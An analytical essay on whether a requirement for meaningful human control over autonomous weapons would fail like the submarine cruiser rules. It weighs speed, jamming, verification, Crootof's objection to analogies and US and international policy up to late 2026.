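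A human control requirement could be a rule on use or a ban on certain weapons. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer says most people expect a new law to create a positive duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. That would be a rule on use, since armies could keep their weapons as long as they controlled them. A ban would instead prohibit weapons that attack without human approval. Sauer notes that one might call these "two sides of the same coin", but treats them as different approaches.

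Even if worded as a ban, a requirement for human control would be less clear than the ban on gas. Soldiers can usually tell when an enemy has used gas, but they cannot easily tell whether a person approved a drone's attack, and the same drone might be able to operate with or without approval. Trabucco similarly points out that inspectors could count chemical stockpiles and watch their destruction, but that algorithms leave few physical traces.

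States do not agree on what to ban. Reeves and colleagues compare the American definition of an autonomous weapon, which depends on whether an operator has to intervene, with a British one that requires a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". A ban based on the British definition would cover far fewer weapons.

The ban on blinding lasers was easier to accept because it was narrow. It covers lasers designed to blind people permanently but lets armies dazzle them temporarily, which is about as useful in battle. A human control rule would likewise be easier to accept if armies could obey it and still fight about as well. That would probably matter more than whether the rule was called a ban.

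### How well the model predicts

Watts acknowledges that politics, culture, religion, timing and even personalities can matter more than a weapon's traits, and that a weapon can resist a ban yet tolerate limits on its use. Poison is an awkward case for his model because it could disrupt a whole society by killing its leaders, yet states accepted a ban. He suggests that poison was disruptive politically but not on the battlefield. This is plausible, but the model's six criteria have no fixed weights, so one can explain almost any outcome afterward by deciding which criteria mattered most.

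Judgments about effectiveness are especially open to circular reasoning. Watts thinks gas was easier to ban because it offered little military advantage. Scharre and Lamberth disagree with him, arguing that even the threat of gas forces soldiers into masks and protective clothing, which slow them down and make them shoot less accurately. If armies had gone on using gas, historians could easily have cited these advantages to explain why the ban failed. To avoid this, one has to look at how useful governments thought a weapon was before they decided whether to regulate it. Such evidence exists for the submarine, since Britain would hardly have tried so hard to abolish a weapon it thought useless. Watts's 2016 paper is also valuable because he made his prediction in advance.

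Landmines are the best evidence that campaigning can overcome resistance. Many armies had them in large numbers, and they caused the kind of physical injury that states do not usually regulate. The push for a ban began around 1970 and had no immediate success. Watts credits decades of well-researched, coordinated lobbying with the eventual treaties, which first restricted how armies could use mines and then banned them. The campaign against mines continued until it got results, unlike the letters to the American delegation at Washington, which were a response to one conference. Even so, the United States, Russia and China, which had invested heavily in mines, resisted the ban. A human control treaty could likewise attract many members but not the countries that rely most on autonomous weapons.

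In *A matter of time* (*International Affairs*, 2025), Sarah Percy and Neil Renic argue that judging a rule by its early results is a mistake. They examine the rules on explosive bullets, aerial bombing and blinding lasers. States first tried to regulate each of these before it had seen much use. In their view, even a failed rule can give later lawmakers something to build on.

In 1868, 19 states agreed not to use explosive bullets against one another. Thirty years later Britain was making the dum-dum bullet, which expanded in the body without exploding. The British government argued that the 1868 agreement did not cover the dum-dum, but had trouble answering the charge that the bullet broke the spirit of that agreement. In 1899 other states banned expanding bullets, partly because they resembled explosive ones, and Britain accepted the ban by 1907.

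The history of bombing gives Percy and Renic's argument less support. The 1899 ban expired, and states never adopted the rules that a commission of jurists drafted in 1923. Percy and Renic point out that the League of Nations used the 1923 rules to condemn bombing in Spain and China in the 1930s, and that a Tokyo court relied on them in 1963. But states did not formally agree on rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977, and the destruction of cities in the Second World War may have contributed more to that agreement than the earlier drafts did.

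Even the 1868 ban on explosive bullets is a disputed success. Percy and Renic say it has gone mostly unchallenged, while Watts reports that many experts consider it obsolete because several armies later adopted small exploding rounds for use against vehicles. The ban on expanding bullets is better evidence for Percy and Renic's case, since Watts agrees that states have observed it fairly well.

Percy and Renic accept that the campaign to ban autonomous weapons before their first use appears to have failed. They think its work on defining meaningful human control could still shape a later agreement, perhaps after these weapons have shocked the public or disappointed the armies that bought them. For comparison, 78 years passed between the first ban on bombing and the 1977 rules.

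## Whether human control would fail in the same way

A submarine had to surface to obey the cruiser rules, whereas a weapon under a human control rule may have to wait for a person to decide or keep a link open to that person. How much of a disadvantage either requirement creates depends heavily on what the weapon is attacking and which form of control the rule requires.

### Speed

Suppose a warship's radar picks up eight missiles that will hit in 20 seconds, and an officer needs 10 seconds to check and approve each shot. She approves the first shot after 10 seconds and the second just as the missiles arrive, so at least six meet no defence. More officers would help, but the enemy can respond by firing more missiles. Giving her only a veto is not much better, because if the system fires at all eight missiles within a few seconds and she needs 10 seconds to spot a mistake, she will spot it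 too late.

Suppose the captain switched on a defensive mode an hour earlier, after checking that no airliners or friendly aircraft were nearby. The system may fire only at objects that fly like anti-ship missiles, and he will switch it off before the ship reaches a busy air route. It can engage all eight missiles at once, but a person has still decided what it may attack, where and for how long. Sauer counts a very similar arrangement on a frigate as human control "in design and use". He would require much more human control over an AI-assisted tank gun in a city, where he thinks a person who understands the situation should trigger every shell.

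Armed forces have for years used defences that people activate, monitor and can override. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, give the American Patriot and Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome as examples. These systems shoot at other machines, generally where there is little risk to civilians. So the speed argument is strongest where armed forces already have a workable form of control.

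In attack, speed matters less than people often assume. A ten-second delay makes no difference against a bridge, though it can matter against a moving vehicle. Anderson and colleagues point out that a shorter delay also gives civilians less time to wander into the target area. Their example is Libya in 2011, where NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow to hit vehicles moving around a city, and commanders asked for armed American drones. NATO wanted aircraft that could stay over the target for longer, and the drones provided this while remote pilots still made the decisions.

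Large numbers of weapons are a harder problem. One attraction of autonomy, according to Sauer, is that one person could operate dozens or hundreds of weapons. If 100 drones found targets at the same moment and one officer took 10 seconds over each, the last drone would wait almost 17 minutes. Requiring approval for each attack would remove much of the advantage of a swarm. Limits set in advance would avoid the delay, but they are far riskier for drones hunting vehicles near a town than for a ship shooting down missiles at sea. The submarine comparison fits well here because, in both cases, the rule that best protects civilians also makes the weapon much less useful.

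### Jamming

The operator of an ordinary attack drone steers by video, using a radio link that carries the picture back and the commands out. An enemy can jam the link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies until the drone can no longer pick out its commands or the operator loses the picture. This often happens near the target, where the drone is flying low and closest to the enemy's jammers. An enemy can also trace radio signals to the people sending them. Keeping the link open is therefore quite like a submarine surfacing, since it gives up concealment and exposes the weapon to attack.

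The war in Ukraine suggests that requiring a person to steer a drone until impact can make it much less effective. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that automated guidance raised drones' success rate from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At those rates, an army needs five to ten manually flown drones for each hit, but fewer than two with automated guidance. These are estimates, not trial results, but even if they are far off, an army bound by such a rule would need many more drones for each hit.

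Requiring a person to approve each attack would be much less of a military handicap. In a common version of automated final guidance, the operator picks a target on the screen and the software follows it for the last stretch, when jamming may cut the radio link. The operator has already approved the attack by then, but can't call it off if the link fails.

With fibre-optic drones, the operator keeps even that chance. In 2025 both Russia and Ukraine flew large numbers of drones that unwind a thin glass fibre behind them. The video and commands travel through the fibre, so radio jamming does not affect them and the operator can watch until impact. The spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and the drone can fly no farther than the length of its cable, often 10 to 20 kilometres. Still, submarine crews never had a comparable invention that let them search a merchant ship from underwater.

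That leaves drones that fly beyond the reach of a cable, into heavy jamming, to look for targets that nobody has picked yet. Nobody can approve or veto such an attack, so an army has to set limits in advance or not send the drone. The attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia came close to this, although its operators had chosen the place. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), armed forces have used drones that strike independently in a few conflicts, but not yet widely. Software that finds its own targets is harder to build than software that follows a target someone has chosen, so restraint does not fully explain the limited use.

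Cutting the link has its own dangers. Sauer notes that Iran seems to have captured an American drone in 2011 by feeding it false GPS signals while it was navigating by itself. Image recognition is also easy to fool. A few strips of reflective tape on a stop sign can mislead a self-driving car, and an enemy will try much harder to mislead a weapon.

### How far the two cases match

A submarine captain who surfaced risked his boat and everyone on board, whereas an army that makes a drone wait for approval usually risks only the drone. Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that a machine can delay returning fire because it has no life to protect. That is also a good argument for human control, since a machine that can delay firing can wait for a person's approval. But the difference is smaller when the weapon is protecting people. In the missile example, a slow approval would endanger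 the ship's crew.

The rules for submarines also came from those for surface ships, whereas governments writing rules for autonomous weapons can require different kinds of control for missile defence and for a tank gun in a city. Bell would allow more autonomy in large-scale combat, where he thinks soldiers are easier to tell from civilians, and less in crowded cities.

Anderson and colleagues think states will comply with an international agreement only if it largely records practices they have already converged on. This is persuasive as a prediction, and the Protocol is a good example of the opposite approach. But a rule that follows existing practice will not forbid much that armies want to do. Flexible rules are also easier to dispute. Governments disagreed about whether an armed freighter was still a merchant ship, and "enough control for the circumstances" would be a much vaguer term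 than "merchant ship".

Commanders have their own reasons to want control, whereas a submarine captain gained little from warning a merchant ship, except perhaps saving a torpedo. Sauer describes a war game at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which players set their forces to "full auto" to show resolve. In one case the machines responded with force to a situation nobody had anticipated, which escalated the conflict without the players intending it. In a June letter, US senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would stop adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons to hit American troops or civilians.

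These are strong reasons for testing weapons, limiting where they operate and being able to switch them off, but weaker reasons for having a human approve every attack. They also give an army more reason to protect its own soldiers than to protect enemy civilians. A commander who is losing may accept more accidents for more speed.

Violations of a human control requirement are harder to detect than violations of the submarine rules. When a submarine sank a ship without warning, there were often survivors to report it, and sometimes a neutral government protested, as in 1915 and 1916. An attack by an autonomous weapon leaves no such evidence that a human decision was missing.

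Anderson and colleagues make a related argument against bans. A weapon with a human override has basically the same design as one without, so anyone who can build the first can probably reprogram it into the second. Even with the override, the weapon may in practice be autonomous if its operators are poorly trained or have too little time. They conclude that a ban would be easy to get around and very hard to enforce.

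They are right about enforcement, but removing an override is not uniquely easy, since a navy could switch from lawful to unlawful submarine warfare with a single order and no reprogramming. The important difference is that other countries soon found out when one did. If they cannot tell whether an army has dropped human approval, they have little basis for threatening it, and each side may assume that the other has already cheated.

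Bell wants weapons to keep a record of their decisions that investigators can check afterwards. That would help a government discipline its own forces, but it would convince outsiders only if the government handed over records they could trust. Limits on what a weapon may attack are easier to monitor. If a treaty forbade autonomous attacks on people, for example, the victims would be evidence of a possible violation, though investigators would still have to show that no person had chosen the targets.

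### Crootof's objection to analogies

Rebecca Crootof doubts that such comparisons are a good basis for law. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018), she examines four analogies, which treat autonomous weapons as ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers or animals used in war. She accepts that analogies make new technology easier to understand and help extend old law to it, but argues that all four misrepresent legally important features and narrow people's ideas of what the technology could become.

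Her best example is the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. If an autonomous weapon is like other weapons, it is lawful as long as someone can use it while respecting that distinction. If it is like a combatant, it has to make the distinction itself, which she thought no existing system could do. So the choice of analogy settles the legal question before anyone has argued it. She finds that supporters and opponents of a ban both switch between the analogies when it suits them.

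This does not defeat the submarine comparison, which is a prediction about how governments will behave when following a rule puts them at a disadvantage in war. Evidence about that disadvantage and about how governments behave can confirm or refute the prediction. The comparison does not depend on autonomous weapons legally counting as submarines, or on whether the cruiser rules should apply to them.

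But her warning about narrowed thinking does apply. A submarine was a single vessel with a captain who knew whether he had given a warning. Crootof expects autonomous weapons to include malware and networks of sensors and robots, where it may be hard to tell which person decided what. Someone thinking of submarines will think first about the danger of obeying the rule, and may overlook how easily an army could break it without anyone noticing, perhaps even its own commanders.

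### What current rules would require

The U.S. Department of Defense sets out American policy in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that, as Bell complains, does not define human control. Senior officials must review autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as in the missile example. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack.

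On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises the order as requiring autonomous weapons to respect the chain of command, commanders to be personally accountable, and the policy to be reviewed every year. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published by NOTUS, put the deadline in early September. Press coverage from that summer describes the order but no finished text, so the 2023 wording is the firmer guide to what the policy requires.

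Other decisions that year pointed towards looser control. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring companies to allow it "any lawful use" of their AI models. It also took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

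The meaning of "lawful" is disputed here. Jensen (2020) argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that existing law requires an attacker to take certain precautions but does not say that a human must do the analysis. The Red Cross reads the same law as requiring judgments by the people who plan and carry out attacks. States disagree too, so without a new rule a government can claim to be obeying the law while letting a machine choose targets.

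In November 2026 Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that none of the written statements from the talks mentioned this agreement.

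The Geneva decision that month left the content of the rules open. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had unsuccessfully proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook at once.

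| Text | What it says | Least control that would satisfy it | Likely cost in a major war |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive (2023) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Limits set in advance | Low |
| US order to revise it (June 2026) | Weapons respect the chain of command; commanders are accountable | Limits set in advance | Low |
| US and Chinese statements (November 2026) | Humans always involved, or always in control | Limits set in advance, on a loose reading; approval of each attack, on a strict one | Low on the loose reading; very high against missile salvos on the strict one |
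| Geneva decision (November 2026) | Rules to follow within two years | Undecided | Depends on the draft |

The loose reading of the US and Chinese statements is much more likely, since the United States already relies on defences that fire without approval for each shot. On that reading, both countries could probably keep their word in a major war, because their commitments would be much less strict than the cruiser rules and would rarely stop them from fighting as they wished. But those commitments might do little to protect civilians, since a commander could comply by sending drones into a city for a day with a list of permitted targets.

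The Geneva negotiators could demand stricter human control where it would put armies at less of a disadvantage. They could accept limits set in advance for missile defence, but require a person to choose the target when a weapon attacks people or operates among civilians. Automated final guidance and fibre-optic links show that armies can often keep a person choosing targets despite jamming, though not with large swarms or at long range. But Russia or the United States could block such a text under the convention's consensus rule. Some observers and former military officials want states to consider negotiating elsewhere. That would remove the veto, but the countries with the most to give up could stay out, as with landmines.
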